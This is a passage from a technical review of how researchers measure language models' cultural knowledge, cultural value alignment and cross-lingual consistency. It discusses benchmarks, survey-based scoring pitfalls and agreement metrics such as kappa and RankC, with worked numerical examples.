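Repeating the whole test hardly changed a model's total score. In an audit of 15 models, the standard deviation across five runs averaged 0.83 points. Answers to individual questions varied much more. Chen and colleagues drew up to 32 answers to each question and found a wide gap between an upper bound, which counts a question as correct if any answer is right, and a lower bound, which counts it as wrong if any answer is wrong.

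A model's total score can stay stable across runs even when its individual answers change. One model might always get the same 60 percent of questions right, while another has a 60 percent chance on every question. Both would average 60 percent over five runs. The share of questions answered correctly at least once (the upper bound) and the share answered correctly all five times (the lower bound) would both be 60 percent for the first model, but 99 and 8 percent for the second. The second model's total would vary by about 1.5 points from run to run. The real models' totals vary by 0.83 points, so they fall somewhere between the two. A user who asks a question only once therefore cannot tell whether the model would consistently answer it correctly.

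Web search did not solve the problem. When Chen and colleagues supplied search results along with the question, GPT-5.2 and Doubao-2.0-Lite gained 4 to 5 points and DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed at 18.5 percent. Chen and colleagues attribute these results to local sources that search engines index poorly and to models that fail to use the evidence they receive. The experiment used only one search system, and its conditions evidently differed from those of the main test, where DeepSeek-V3.2 got 39.0 percent right.

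Translating the questions into English raised the average score from 21.1 to 25.5, almost as much as adding search results in the original language, which raised it to 25.9. This is surprising because Chen and colleagues found direct evidence in English for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions. The models may have learned some answers from text in other languages and been better at producing them in English.

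### Knowledge that a model holds but does not produce

Myung and colleagues found on BLEnD that models answer better in the local language when that language has plenty of training text, and better in English when it does not. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, scores 62.90 on questions about Spain in Spanish but 52.67 in English. On questions about Ethiopia, it scores 4.24 in Amharic and 40.68 in English. The questions are the same in both languages, so a wrong answer in one does not show that the model lacks the fact.

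Soegeng, Sutanto and Nguyen (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Consensus*, tried to transfer answers from the language where this model is stronger to the one where it is weaker. They had the model write questions based on existing collections of cultural statements, translated each question into the local language, and had the model answer several times in both languages. They used a second program to measure how similar the answers in each language were, and treated the language with more agreement as the stronger one. They then translated its most typical answer into the weaker language and trained the model to criticise its old answer in that language and replace it with the translated one.

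After this training, the model's average on BLEnD's English questions rose from 53.56 to 58.93, with gains for all 16 countries and regions. Spain's score rose from 52.67 to 61.62 and Mexico's from 58.46 to 65.76. Since no person or stronger model supplied the answers, the improvement suggests that the model already had some of this knowledge but did not produce it when asked in English, and that a score in one language can therefore underestimate what a model knows.

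It is less clear how much of the gain came from retrieving such knowledge. When Soegeng and colleagues chose the training answers at random instead of by consistency, the English score still rose to 55.86, which they attribute to practice in criticising and correcting answers. Consistency therefore accounts for about 3 of the 5.4 points. They list 981 of the 5,007 cultural training examples as English and the rest as local. If that label refers to the language being corrected, most of the transfer ran from English to the local languages, where the average score barely changed (45.72 to 45.87). Spanish improved, but Chinese fell from 60.13 to 55.70 and Amharic from 4.24 to 1.69. Agreement among a model's own answers is a poor guide when the model confidently repeats a mistake. The experiment also covers only one small model.

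### Which culture a model prefers

Someone who knows that many Arabs drink tea after evening prayer may still suggest a beer out of habit. Naous and colleagues found that GPT-4 and an Arabic-focused model similarly suggested alcoholic drinks when completing Arabic sentences that mentioned prayer. To measure such preferences, the researchers collected 20,368 Arab and Western names, dishes, drinks, places and other items. They also took 628 sentences from Twitter posts and replaced the item in each with a blank. Of these, 250 clearly refer to Arab culture and 378 are neutral.

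One of the Arabic sentences reads, in translation, "What the world spoils my Arab cooking skills will fix, today I made ____". The test compares the probability that the model gives to each Arab dish with the probability it gives to each Western one. For a sentence t, N Arab items a and M Western items b, the Cultural Bias Score is

CBS = (1 / NM) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[P(bⱼ | t) > P(aᵢ | t)]

The term in brackets is 1 if the Western item is more probable and 0 otherwise. For example, a model might give maqluba a probability of 0.03, kabsa 0.01, lasagne 0.02 and pot roast 0.005. Lasagne is more probable than kabsa, but the Arab dish is more probable in the other three pairs, so the score is 1 in 4, or 25 percent. A model with no preference would score 50 percent.

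For sentences with an Arab context, the ideal score is close to 0. The models averaged between 40 and 60 percent, about the same as on neutral sentences, so the context made little difference. Models trained only on Arabic also scored high, which Naous and colleagues suggest is because Arabic text often discusses Western subjects. They found the strongest Western preference in Arabic Wikipedia and the weakest in local news and tweets. Adding a few Arab items to the prompt as examples lowered the score for most models.

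Naous and colleagues calculated the score by comparing 50 Arab and 50 Western items at a time, which does not measure what a user would see. If a model gave kabsa a 90 percent probability and ranked the other 49 Arab dishes below every Western one, it would score 98 percent for Western preference, even though it would write "kabsa" nine times out of ten. The score also treats the Arab world as a single culture, so a Moroccan dish counts the same as an Iraqi one in Baghdad. Neutral sentences have no agreed target. Naous and colleagues point out that an Arabic speaker living outside the Arab world may prefer the local culture.

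### Scoring free text

A more direct approach is to examine what a model writes. In *MAKIEVAL*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for texts of about 50 words on everyday scenes, such as a person from a given country having dinner. They covered six topics, 19 countries and regions and 13 languages, and collected 500 texts for each combination. GPT-4o-mini, one of the models tested, picked out the dishes, books or other items in each text. A program then matched them to entries in Wikidata, an open database that gives an item the same identifier in every language.

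The researchers computed four measures from the matched items:

- *Granularity* is how specific the items are. A book title scores higher than a genre.
- *Diversity* is the number of different items.
- *Culture specificity* is the share of items that come from the country in the prompt.
- *Culture consensus* is the number of items that appear in both of two languages, divided by the number that appear in either.

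In their worked example, a model writes three texts in each of three languages about an American reading a favourite book. The English texts mention *To Kill a Mockingbird* twice and *The Great Gatsby* once. The German texts mention *To Kill a Mockingbird*, *The Old Man and the Sea* and *The Hobbit*. The Chinese texts mention *In Search of Lost Time*, *Pride and Prejudice* and science fiction in general.

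| Measure | English | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granularity | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Diversity | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Culture specificity | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |

English and German share one of four books, a consensus of 0.25, and Chinese shares none with either. (Zhao and colleagues' illustration gives 0.33 for Chinese specificity and 0.5 for consensus, which do not follow from the books it lists.)

In the full study, granularity depended mostly on the language of the prompt and hardly on the country. Consensus was low, from 0.11 for Mistral to 0.21 for the larger Llama model, so a model mostly mentions different things when it writes about the same country in two languages. Naming the country increased specificity most when the prompt was in English. For one Llama model, naming Japan raised specificity by 0.22 in English and 0.13 in Japanese. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the large share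 of English in the training data.

High scores on these measures are not always good. In one setting, 499 of 500 English texts about an American reader mentioned *To Kill a Mockingbird*. That model would score very high on specificity and granularity, and only its low diversity score would show that it had named almost no other book. Meanwhile, a text about an American who enjoys *Pride and Prejudice* lowers the specificity score. The measures also work only if the model can write in the language being tested. Zhao and colleagues dropped Hausa and Yoruba because several models produced text unrelated to the prompt.

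### The trivia objection

In *Culture is Not Trivia*, Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) argue that no collection of facts can stand in for a culture. Drawing on sociolinguistics, they describe culture as something people create as they interact, and the same person may take on different roles with different listeners. Of the 57 papers on culture in language technology that they examined, 36 percent used nationality to mark the boundaries between cultures.

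Zhou and colleagues are most critical of systems that extract cultural facts from online discussion. They conclude that these systems mainly learn stereotypes, because online discussion is full of beliefs that people hold about other groups. For example, people in the American Midwest call fizzy drinks "pop", but "Midwesterners say pop" is also a belief that others hold about them. BLEnD is less exposed to this problem because it asks people about their own country, although asking what is common there still invites them to generalise.

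MSQA is more open to the criticism that it tests trivia. One question is where and when the first congress of Tver zemstvo doctors opened (a zemstvo was a local council in imperial Russia). Most Russians today would presumably not know the answer, which is Tver, on 7 June 1871. MSQA also requires each question to have a single answer that never changes, which excludes customs that people dispute or are abandoning.

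Chen and colleagues reply that local knowledge is necessary for cultural alignment but not sufficient, because a model may know the facts and still apply them badly. Without the facts, it cannot reliably choose the right envelope. They also give the examples of an advertisement that wishes Chinese customers a happy Qingming, a festival for remembering the dead, and a gift assistant that suggests twelve roses for a Russian birthday, although Russians associate even numbers of flowers with funerals.

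These examples are invented, but they make a good case for testing customs. They give less reason to ask the Tver question, which a gift assistant can get wrong without harm. Only 186 of MSQA's 1,064 questions concern social norms and customs. Obscure questions may still indicate how much local text a model has learned from. To show that they also measure fitting behaviour, researchers would have to find that models with higher scores make fewer mistakes in situations like the envelope and rose examples.

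Zhou and colleagues propose a more modest goal, localisation, which means adapting a system to particular users in a particular setting. Someone developing an assistant for a Japanese gift shop could ask local customers whether its suggestions are appropriate, without measuring its knowledge of Japanese culture as a whole.

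## Whether survey-based alignment scores measure a stable property

When researchers say a model holds American values, they usually mean that its answers to survey questions resembled those of Americans. This describes the model only if the result would be much the same with the answer options in another order, or on a five-point scale instead of a four-point one. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, identify three assumptions behind such claims. *Stability* means the result holds when the question's format changes but its meaning does not. *Extrapolability* means a match with a culture on a few value dimensions predicts a match on the others. *Steerability* means a prompt can reliably make a model answer as people from a given culture do.

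They tested all three on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, mostly at temperature zero and with three runs of each question. Developers have since replaced these models, so the exact effect sizes may not hold for current ones.

### Changing the format

Khan and colleagues first tested stability by reversing the order of the four options in 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. On a question about the importance of religion, 1 meant "very important" in one version and "not at all important" in the other, so a model that tended to answer 2 would call religion rather important in the first and not very important in the second. They also varied whether the model had to reply with the option's number or its text.

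All five models' answers differed significantly between formats. On a scale from 0 to 1, the effect often exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. Khan and colleagues compute the effect as |w₁μ₁ − w₂μ₂|, where μ is the average answer in each format and w is that format's share of the answers. With equal shares, this is half the difference between the averages, so an effect of 0.114 means the averages differ by 0.228. The comparison with countries therefore understates how far the answers moved.

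In the second test, Khan and colleagues looked for preferences in a task. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters for technology jobs in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. The models judged 100 pairs of letters per dimension. Khan and colleagues varied whether the models compared the letters or rated each one alone, the number of points on the scale (four, five or six), the role given in the prompt (hiring manager, job applicant or career coach), and whether the models had to give reasons. An asterisk marks effects with p < 0.05.

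| Dimension | Compare or rate alone | Length of scale | Role | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.043 | 0.069* | 0.293* | 0.178 |
| Indulgence | 0.168* | 0.088* | 0.064 | 0.487* |
| Long-term orientation | 0.053 | 0.067* | 0.367* | 0.770* |
| Masculinity | 0.076* | 0.031 | 0.088 | 0.283* |
| Power distance | 0.025 | 0.046* | 0.106 | 0.015 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.102* | 0.043* | 0.338* | 0.298 |

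Fourteen of the 24 effects are significant, whereas chance alone would produce about one. Effect sizes cannot be compared across columns because Khan and colleagues used different formulas and scales for different manipulations.

The role manipulation is also less trivial than they suggest. The hiring manager works for an organisation "focused on improvement and progress", but the other two prompts contain no such phrase. Role had its largest effect on long-term orientation, where a model might reasonably respond to those words. The instructions for giving reasons are also inconsistent, because the model is supposed to reason before rating but the answer template puts the rating first. Reversing the options or lengthening the scale raises neither problem.

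Leaving out a neutral option can produce an apparent preference. Mazeika and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality, based on questions that forced it to choose. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between saving a person from one country and a person from another, for every pairing of 11 countries. Its answers on a four-point scale produced a ranking of the countries, but on a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, it chose the middle every time. The ranking therefore depends on whether the researcher offers a neutral option. This doesn't prove that GPT-4o is indifferent, since it may have learned to give the neutral answer whenever one is available.

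### Other dimensions and other countries

To test extrapolability, Khan and colleagues divided 65 countries among the five models and had each model answer Hofstede's questionnaire as a typical person from each of its countries. They grouped the countries by their scores on all six dimensions, then regrouped them using every smaller set of dimensions, and measured how well the groupings agreed. Agreement was close to chance with one or two dimensions and rose above 0.8 (1 is perfect agreement) as they added more.

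The human data gave much the same result. Nations that resemble each other on individualism may differ on indulgence, so judging a culture by a few dimensions has this weakness for people as well as models. The test is also indirect, because it shows that groups of countries change with the dimensions used but does not show whether a model that matches Japan on one dimension will match it on another.

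To test steerability, they asked the models to answer GlobalOpinionQA questions as a typical person from each of 15 countries. The average distance between a model's answers and a country's was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries' answers. When they used a program to search for a better prompt, with example answers drawn from half the questions, the ratio fell to 1.94. They conclude that people from another country are a better guide to a nation's opinions than a model instructed to imitate that nation.

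Part of this gap may arise because single answers limit how close a model can come to a population, as they did in the study by Wedgwood and colleagues. If a country's average is 0.5 on the 0 to 1 scale, even a perfectly informed model must choose an option at least 0.17 away, which is more than the 0.1 between two countries with averages of 0.45 and 0.55. The fall from 6.14 to 1.94 also shows that the prompt's wording matters a great deal, which fits the much better results Daryani and colleagues got in 2026 by naming the country.

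### Prompting, decoding and metric

How a model's answers are collected can change which country it appears to resemble. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) put 143 World Values Survey questions to four small models in English, German and Czech, and compared their answers with those of people in six countries. The models either gave only a number or wrote a chain of thought first. Libovický generated the answers either by *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most probable next token, or by sampling.

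The table shows English results for two of the models. The distance is the average squared difference between the model's average answer and the population's, with every answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Form of answer | Decoding | Distance from United States | Closest of the six countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Number only | Greedy | 0.094 | United States |
| Mistral | Number only | Sampled | 0.041 | United Kingdom |
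| Mistral | Chain of thought | Greedy | 0.188 | China |
| Mistral | Chain of thought | Sampled | 0.022 | United States |
| EuroLLM | Number only | Greedy | 0.165 | China |
| EuroLLM | Number only | Sampled | 0.059 | Iran |
| EuroLLM | Chain of thought | Greedy | 0.130 | United States and United Kingdom |
| EuroLLM | Chain of thought | Sampled | 0.125 | Iran |

By the same measure, Britain is 0.022 from Czechia and Germany is 0.069 from Iran. With answers sampled after a chain of thought, Mistral is as close to Americans as Britons are to Czechs, but with greedy decoding it is almost three times as far from Americans as Germans are from Iranians.

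Sampling brought all four models' answers closer to those of the United States. Some of this is again arithmetic, since averaging many samples can give a value between two options, which a single greedy answer cannot. Libovický recommends chain of thought with at least 100 samples, partly because it resembles ordinary use and partly because it gives the best alignment. The second reason is weak because alignment is what the study is meant to measure. It also does not hold for EuroLLM, whose sampled answers moved further from those of the United States with chain of thought.

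The choice of metric also matters. Across all conditions, the squared difference and Kullback-Leibler divergence correlated at only 0.47. Both treat each question separately, so Libovický added a *self-correlation distance*, which compares how answers to different questions correlate. He calculated these correlations across respondents for human populations and across sampled conversations for models. On this measure, other countries were between 0.78 and 0.95 from the United States, and the models between 1.17 and 2.13. Mistral's best match on single questions, 0.022, came with a self-correlation distance of 1.62, because its answers were more strongly correlated with each other than people's are.

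This is evidence for the objection that a model can match the average answer to every question while combining opinions in ways that no person does. However, each model answered the whole questionnaire in one conversation, with its earlier answers in context, so some of the excess correlation may come from repeating them.

### First tokens and written answers

*Look at the Text* (2024) explains that ranking answer options by probability was a practical way to score early language models such as GPT-3, which followed instructions poorly and so produced free text that was hard to interpret. Models tuned for conversation write usable answers, but Wang and colleagues pointed out that these answers may open with a word such as "Sure".

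Suppose a model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.90 as its first token, and A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.03, 0.005, 0.01 and 0.005. A researcher who rescales the four letters' probabilities to add up to 1 would report 60 percent for A and 20 percent for C. But the model will usually begin with "Sure, my answer is", and given those words, C may have a probability of 0.9. The rescaled figures describe only the rare replies that open with a letter. Rescaling also hides refusals, since a model that would nearly always decline to answer still gives some probability to each letter.

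On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, *Look at the Text* found that written answers were generally more accurate than first-token choices. Opinion questions have no answer key, so researchers cannot use accuracy to choose between the two methods. Written answers are the relevant measure for claims about what users will read. But using them does not remove the format effects, which Khan and colleagues found when they gave their models the options and had them reply in writing.

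### Averaging over formats

If a model favours the first option, researchers can present every question with its answer options in both orders and average the results. The questionnaires in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) have two versions with opposite orders for this reason. Repeating an identical prompt is a poor substitute. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, cite an estimate by Žatuchin that increasing the repeats from 1 to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

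Averaging cancels a bias but doesn't show whether the model holds an opinion. A model that always picks the first option scores 50 percent after the swap, the same as one with evenly divided views. To distinguish them, researchers also need to report how often the answer changes with the order. Didenko and colleagues also describe a study of 56 models by Meyer et al., which used questionnaires containing both statements of a trait and statements of its opposite. People who agreed with one kind tended to reject the other, with correlations of −0.69 to −0.82. For the models, the correlations were between +0.61 and +0.81, so models that agreed with one kind tended to agree with both. Balancing the two kinds removes this tendency from the average, but may leave little of the trait to measure.

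Didenko and colleagues reply to the critics that comparisons between models can be stable even when the scores are not. They gave 20 models 224 scenarios, each with two defensible actions that reflect opposite values, and varied the model's role and the topic. Eleven of the models also answered in Russian and at a second temperature. The models chose the secular or self-expressive action 57 percent of the time when acting on a user's behalf and 80 percent when judging someone else's behaviour. Their rankings still agreed across roles, topics, languages and temperatures more than chance would predict.

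The agreement was strongest at the extremes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed first or second in every role, while T-lite, a Russian model, moved between 4th and 19th place on one axis. The options had a fixed order, and the secular or self-expressive action came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where Didenko and colleagues could identify it automatically. A steady preference for the second option would therefore also produce a steady ranking. Even a sound ranking would show only which model is more secular than another, not how closely either matches a country. The study has no human answers for comparison.

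### Stances from free text

Researchers can avoid answer options by letting the model write freely and labelling the stance afterwards, as Rystrøm and colleagues did with imagined respondents. This removes the effects of option order and forced choice, as well as the first-token problem. The wording of the request can still affect the score, which now also depends on who or what assigns the labels.

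*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov et al., 2026) tested how much results depend on the scoring method by using five methods to identify which of ten basic values each free-text answer expressed. One method found a value in 53 percent of the answers, while the other four found one in 96 or 97 percent. With one method as the reference, the others agreed with it on the most prominent value in 31 to 82 percent of cases. Free text may also contain no stance to extract. Didenko and colleagues mention an earlier check in which five of six GPT-4 replies were balanced between the two sides.

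### Reporting the spread

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* proposes that researchers publish the noise along with the score. For each of 12 models and ten survey questions, it compares three standard deviations:

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

The first is the variation over ten repeats of one prompt, the second is the variation over 30 prompts with different tones and descriptions of the respondent, and the third is the variation between the models' average answers. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 usable cases. It was above 1 on six of the ten questions for GPT-4o and on two for the smaller GPT-4o-mini, so the larger model was not more reliable. Changing only the tone of the prompt moved one model 2.4 units on the cultural map, about as far as some countries are from each other.

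Every model that could be placed on the map was on the self-expression side, and this finding held across prompts. Exact positions were not stable, and some models could not be placed at all. Llama 3.1 8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompts, so averaging over prompts cannot fill in its missing answers.

A good measurement can still have a ratio above 1 because the denominator is the difference between models. If all 12 gave nearly the same answer, even slight noise would exceed that difference. The study recommends excluding questions with a ratio above 1 when drawing conclusions about culture. That would remove a median of four of the ten questions per model, including many on abortion and national pride, and narrow the definition of culture to what models answer consistently. The study notes that the ratio tests reliability, not validity.

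### Predicting behaviour

Libovický concedes that a model may endorse a value in a survey and then write text that conflicts with it. Survey scores would be most convincing if they predicted what models do in other tasks. Several researchers have tested whether scores do this, but for general values rather than national ones.

Chetvergov and colleagues had models rate possible responses to a situation one at a time, then choose between pairs of them in both orders. Of 35 combinations of model and settings, 17 gave enough usable data. All 17 tended to choose the response they had rated higher, with a median score of 0.73 where chance is 0.5, and ten passed every statistical check. Value rankings from ratings and choices had a median correlation of 0.73, but those from ratings and free-written answers had one of only 0.43. Didenko and colleagues quote a median correlation of 0.04 from the same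 study between free-written answers and a standard 40-item values questionnaire, which doesn't share its situations with the other tasks. Ratings seem to predict choices between the same responses fairly well, while general statements about values seem to predict very little.

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave that questionnaire to ten models and 47 Americans, then had them choose between actions in dilemmas taken from Reddit. Questionnaire answers correlated with choices at 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. By this measure, the models were only slightly less consistent than the people, so a weak correlation is not unique to models.

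The models made almost identical choices, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00, so there was hardly any variation in behaviour for questionnaire scores to predict. The average human choices also correlated with the models' at 0.99. This may be because some of the prewritten actions were more sensible than others, whatever values they represented. Choosing from a list is also very different from advising a user. Kovač and colleagues used a donation task, which is closer to real behaviour, and Didenko and colleagues report that its correlations with stated values were below 0.3.

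None of these studies tested whether a model that scores well for Japan behaves more suitably towards Japanese users. To test this, researchers could fix the survey format in advance, score many models for several countries, and have the models draft complaints, give family advice or screen job applications. People from each country would judge the results without knowing which model wrote them. The scores would have to predict those judgements better than general writing ability does, even when the researchers reversed the answer options. The researchers would also need to repeat the test for new models, since *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, reports that measured values change between versions of a model.

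## Cross-lingual stability as the same answer in every language

Questions of fact, unlike questions of opinion, usually have one correct answer, and it is the same in every language. Beijing is the capital of China whether someone asks in Hungarian or Vietnamese. On the consistency stance, a model that answers such a question differently in two languages must be wrong in at least one of them.

Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, argue that a model truly knows a fact only if it can give that fact however the question is phrased, and that a model should serve users similarly well whatever their language. Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, draw on the philosopher Gottlob Frege, who held that the knowledge in a sentence depends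 on what its expressions refer to. "Paris" and its Arabic equivalent refer to the same city, so swapping one for the other should not change what a model recalls about it. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) makes an exception for questions that depend on local custom, such as whether to leave a tip.

The two arguments from Qi and colleagues lead to different conclusions when a model gives the same wrong answer in both languages. The match suggests that the languages share stored information, so Qi and colleagues count it as consistent. Users of both languages get equal treatment, but neither group benefits. Measures differ on whether a shared mistake counts as a success.

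### Equal accuracy and equal answers

The simplest measure is the *accuracy gap*, the difference between the shares of questions a model gets right in two languages. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common-sense reasoning, reports an average accuracy of 66.6 percent in English and 64.0 percent in Chinese. Larger gaps in individual models partly cancel out in these averages. GPT-5.4 with extended thinking scored 8.3 points lower in Chinese than in English, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 6.0 points higher.

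The accuracy gap shows which users get worse service overall, but it compares only totals. Suppose a model answers the same ten questions in English and Turkish. In English it gets questions 1 to 6 right, and in Turkish it gets 1, 2 and 7 to 10 right. Its accuracy is 60 percent in both languages, so the gap is zero, even though it answers eight of the ten questions correctly in only one language.

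A milder version of this happens with real models. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) covers 433 engineering questions, each in Persian and English. Accuracy in the two languages differed by no more than five percentage points for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the models tested chose the same option in both languages on only 74.8 to 83.4 percent of the questions, depending on the model, and answered 13.6 to 19.6 percent correctly in only one language.

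The answers were clearly related across languages. If they had been independent, a model with 80 percent accuracy would have been right in only one language on 32 percent of the questions. Some of the changes may have nothing to do with language, since Chen and colleagues found that models often change their answers when the same question is repeated. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to compare agreement between languages with agreement between two runs in the same language.

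### Overlap of correct answers

One way to compare answers item by item is to divide the number of questions a model gets right in both languages by the number it gets right in at least one:

overlap = right in both / right in at least one

This measure, also called Jaccard similarity, is the size of the intersection of the two sets of correct answers divided by the size of their union. In the English and Turkish example it is 2/10, or 0.2. Qi and colleagues report that Jiang and colleagues used it in 2020 on mBERT, an early multilingual encoder, and found that the highest overlap was 34 percent, between English and Dutch.

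Overlap depends heavily on accuracy. If a model's mistakes in two languages are unrelated, the expected overlap is about 0.18 when it gets 30 percent of the questions right in each, 0.43 at 60 percent and 0.82 at 90 percent. A newer model can have a much higher overlap than an older one just because it makes fewer mistakes. The 0.2 in the example is well below the 0.43 expected by chance, and is the lowest value possible when a model gets six out of ten questions right in each language.

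Overlap is the same whichever language you start from, but the measure in *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) is not. *Fair Fact-Checking* takes the claims a model judges correctly in English and measures the share it also judges correctly in the other language. In the example this is 2/6, or 0.33. If the model were right on all ten questions in English and on two in Turkish, the share would be 0.2 starting from English but 1 starting from Turkish. The measure is useful for judging how well a developer's tests in English predict a model's accuracy in other languages. Like overlap, it does not count being wrong in both languages as agreement.

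A model can score well on these measures without knowing the facts. *SWORD* (2026) tests whether models accept true statements and reject distorted versions of them. Qwen3 models tended to answer "false", which gave them low accuracy on the true statements in Asian languages. On the distorted statements, where "false" is correct, the differences between Western and Asian languages disappeared. *SWORD* attributes this apparent stability to the models' tendency to answer "false".

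### Agreement and chance

*Raw agreement* is the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer in both languages, whether right or wrong. Researchers need to compute it from the answers themselves. If they record only whether each answer was correct, two different wrong answers will count as agreement.

Some agreement across languages is due to chance, especially when a model favours one answer. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put questions from Swiss popular votes to eight models in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9 percent of the votes and Mistral on 50.0 percent. Grok and Qwen tied at 83.3 percent, but Grok answered yes to only 6 to 17 percent of the proposals, depending on the language. At those rates, four independent sets of answers would all match on about 61 percent of the votes. Qwen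 answered yes about half the time, so its answers would all match by chance on only about 12 percent. Qwen's 83.3 percent is therefore stronger evidence of consistency than Grok's.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this when there are two languages:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected if the answers in the two languages were unrelated but each language kept its own rates of right and wrong answers. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement below chance. In the English and Turkish example, the model is right in both languages or wrong in both on two of the ten questions, so Pₒ is 0.2. By chance, it would be right in both with probability 0.6 × 0.6 and wrong in both with probability 0.4 × 0.4, so Pₑ is 0.52. Kappa is then (0.2 − 0.52) / 0.48, or about −0.67.

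*Fleiss's kappa* extends the idea to any number of languages. If n_c of n languages choose option c on a question, the share of language pairs that agree on it is

P = Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Pₒ is the average of P over all questions. Pₑ is the sum of each option's squared share of the pooled answers. The formula for kappa stays the same.

An *intraclass correlation* divides the variation in scores into parts. When researchers group the scores by language, it is

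ICC = σ²_language / (σ²_language + σ²_within)

where σ²_language is the variance between the languages' average scores and σ²_within is the variance of the scores within a language. A low value means that the choice of language has little effect on the average. In the example, both averages are 0.6, so the between-language variance and the correlation are zero. The correlation misses what the accuracy gap misses. It also stays low when the gap is large, because right-or-wrong scores vary so much from question to question. With many questions, accuracies of 80 percent in one language and 60 percent in the other give a correlation of only 0.09.

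The name can also refer to nearly the opposite quantity. If researchers group the scores by question and treat the languages as raters, a high value means the scores agree across languages. One common version of this correlation gives −0.67 for the example, the same as kappa. A published figure is hard to interpret without knowing which grouping the researchers used.

The table compares five ways a model could answer ten questions in English and Turkish. The agreement and kappa columns are based only on whether each answer is correct.

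| Right in English | Right in Turkish | Right in both | Accuracy gap (points) | Overlap | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | ICC by language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.67 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 80 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 9 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.11 | 0 |

Three rows have an overlap of 0.2 but describe very different models. One is equally accurate in both languages but on mostly different questions, one is excellent in English and poor in Turkish, and one is poor in both. The model that gets nine of the ten questions right in each language has matching results on eight of them. Its kappa is still negative, because two languages with 90 percent accuracy would match on 82 percent of questions by chance.

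The same thing happened in *Polistemics* (2026), where three models judged whether other models' political answers were impartial. They agreed unanimously on 93.0 percent of the items, but Fleiss's kappa was only 0.292 because 96.6 percent of all verdicts were passes. The study therefore also reports Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. For two options, it uses 2p(1 − p) instead of p² + (1 − p)², where p is the share of one option. With 96.6 percent passes, this lowers chance agreement from 0.93 to 0.07 and raises the coefficient to about 0.95. The same arithmetic applies when the raters are languages instead of models.

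When one answer dominates, raw agreement therefore overstates consistency, and kappa can understate it. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) recommends publishing raw and chance-corrected agreement together. Readers also need to know how often each answer occurred. Verbal labels can't replace these figures. For example, a kappa of 0.292 is only "fair" on the scale in *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025).

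### Comparing rankings with RankC

Qi and colleagues designed RankC to measure consistency independently of accuracy and to use more than the model's top answer. Their test set, BMLAMA-17, contains 6,792 incomplete statements in 17 languages. Each statement, such as "Steve Jobs worked for", has about ten possible completions. The model ranks these completions by probability in each language, and RankC measures how similar the rankings are between two languages.

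For each j, P@j is the share of the top j candidates in one language that are also among the top j in the other. With N candidates, the consistency of one question is

consistency = Σⱼ wⱼ × P@j, where wⱼ = e^(N − j) / Σₖ e^(N − k)

RankC is the average over all the questions. The weights fall quickly, so the top of the ranking counts most. With three candidates, the weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

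Qi and colleagues illustrate this with the original language of *The Godfather*. When prompted in English, the model ranks the candidates Italian, English, Russian, and in Spanish it ranks them Italian, Russian, English. The top answer matches, so P@1 is 1. Only Italian is in both top twos, so P@2 is 0.5. Both lists contain the same three candidates, so P@3 is 1. The weighted sum is 0.665 + 0.122 + 0.090, which gives a consistency of 0.88 even though the top answer is wrong in both languages.

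If the top two candidates swap places instead, so that the Spanish ranking is English, Italian, Russian, then P@1 is 0 while P@2 and P@3 are both 1. The consistency score falls to 0.245 + 0.090 = 0.335, which is still well above zero even though users would see a different answer in each language.

With three candidates, RankC cannot fall below 0.21, because any two pairs chosen from the three share at least one candidate, so P@2 is at least 0.5, and P@3 is always 1. Two random rankings of three candidates score 0.47 on average. With ten candidates, the minimum is only 0.003, but random rankings still average about 0.16. Unlike kappa, RankC does not subtract the score expected by chance, so scores from questions with different numbers of candidates are not comparable.

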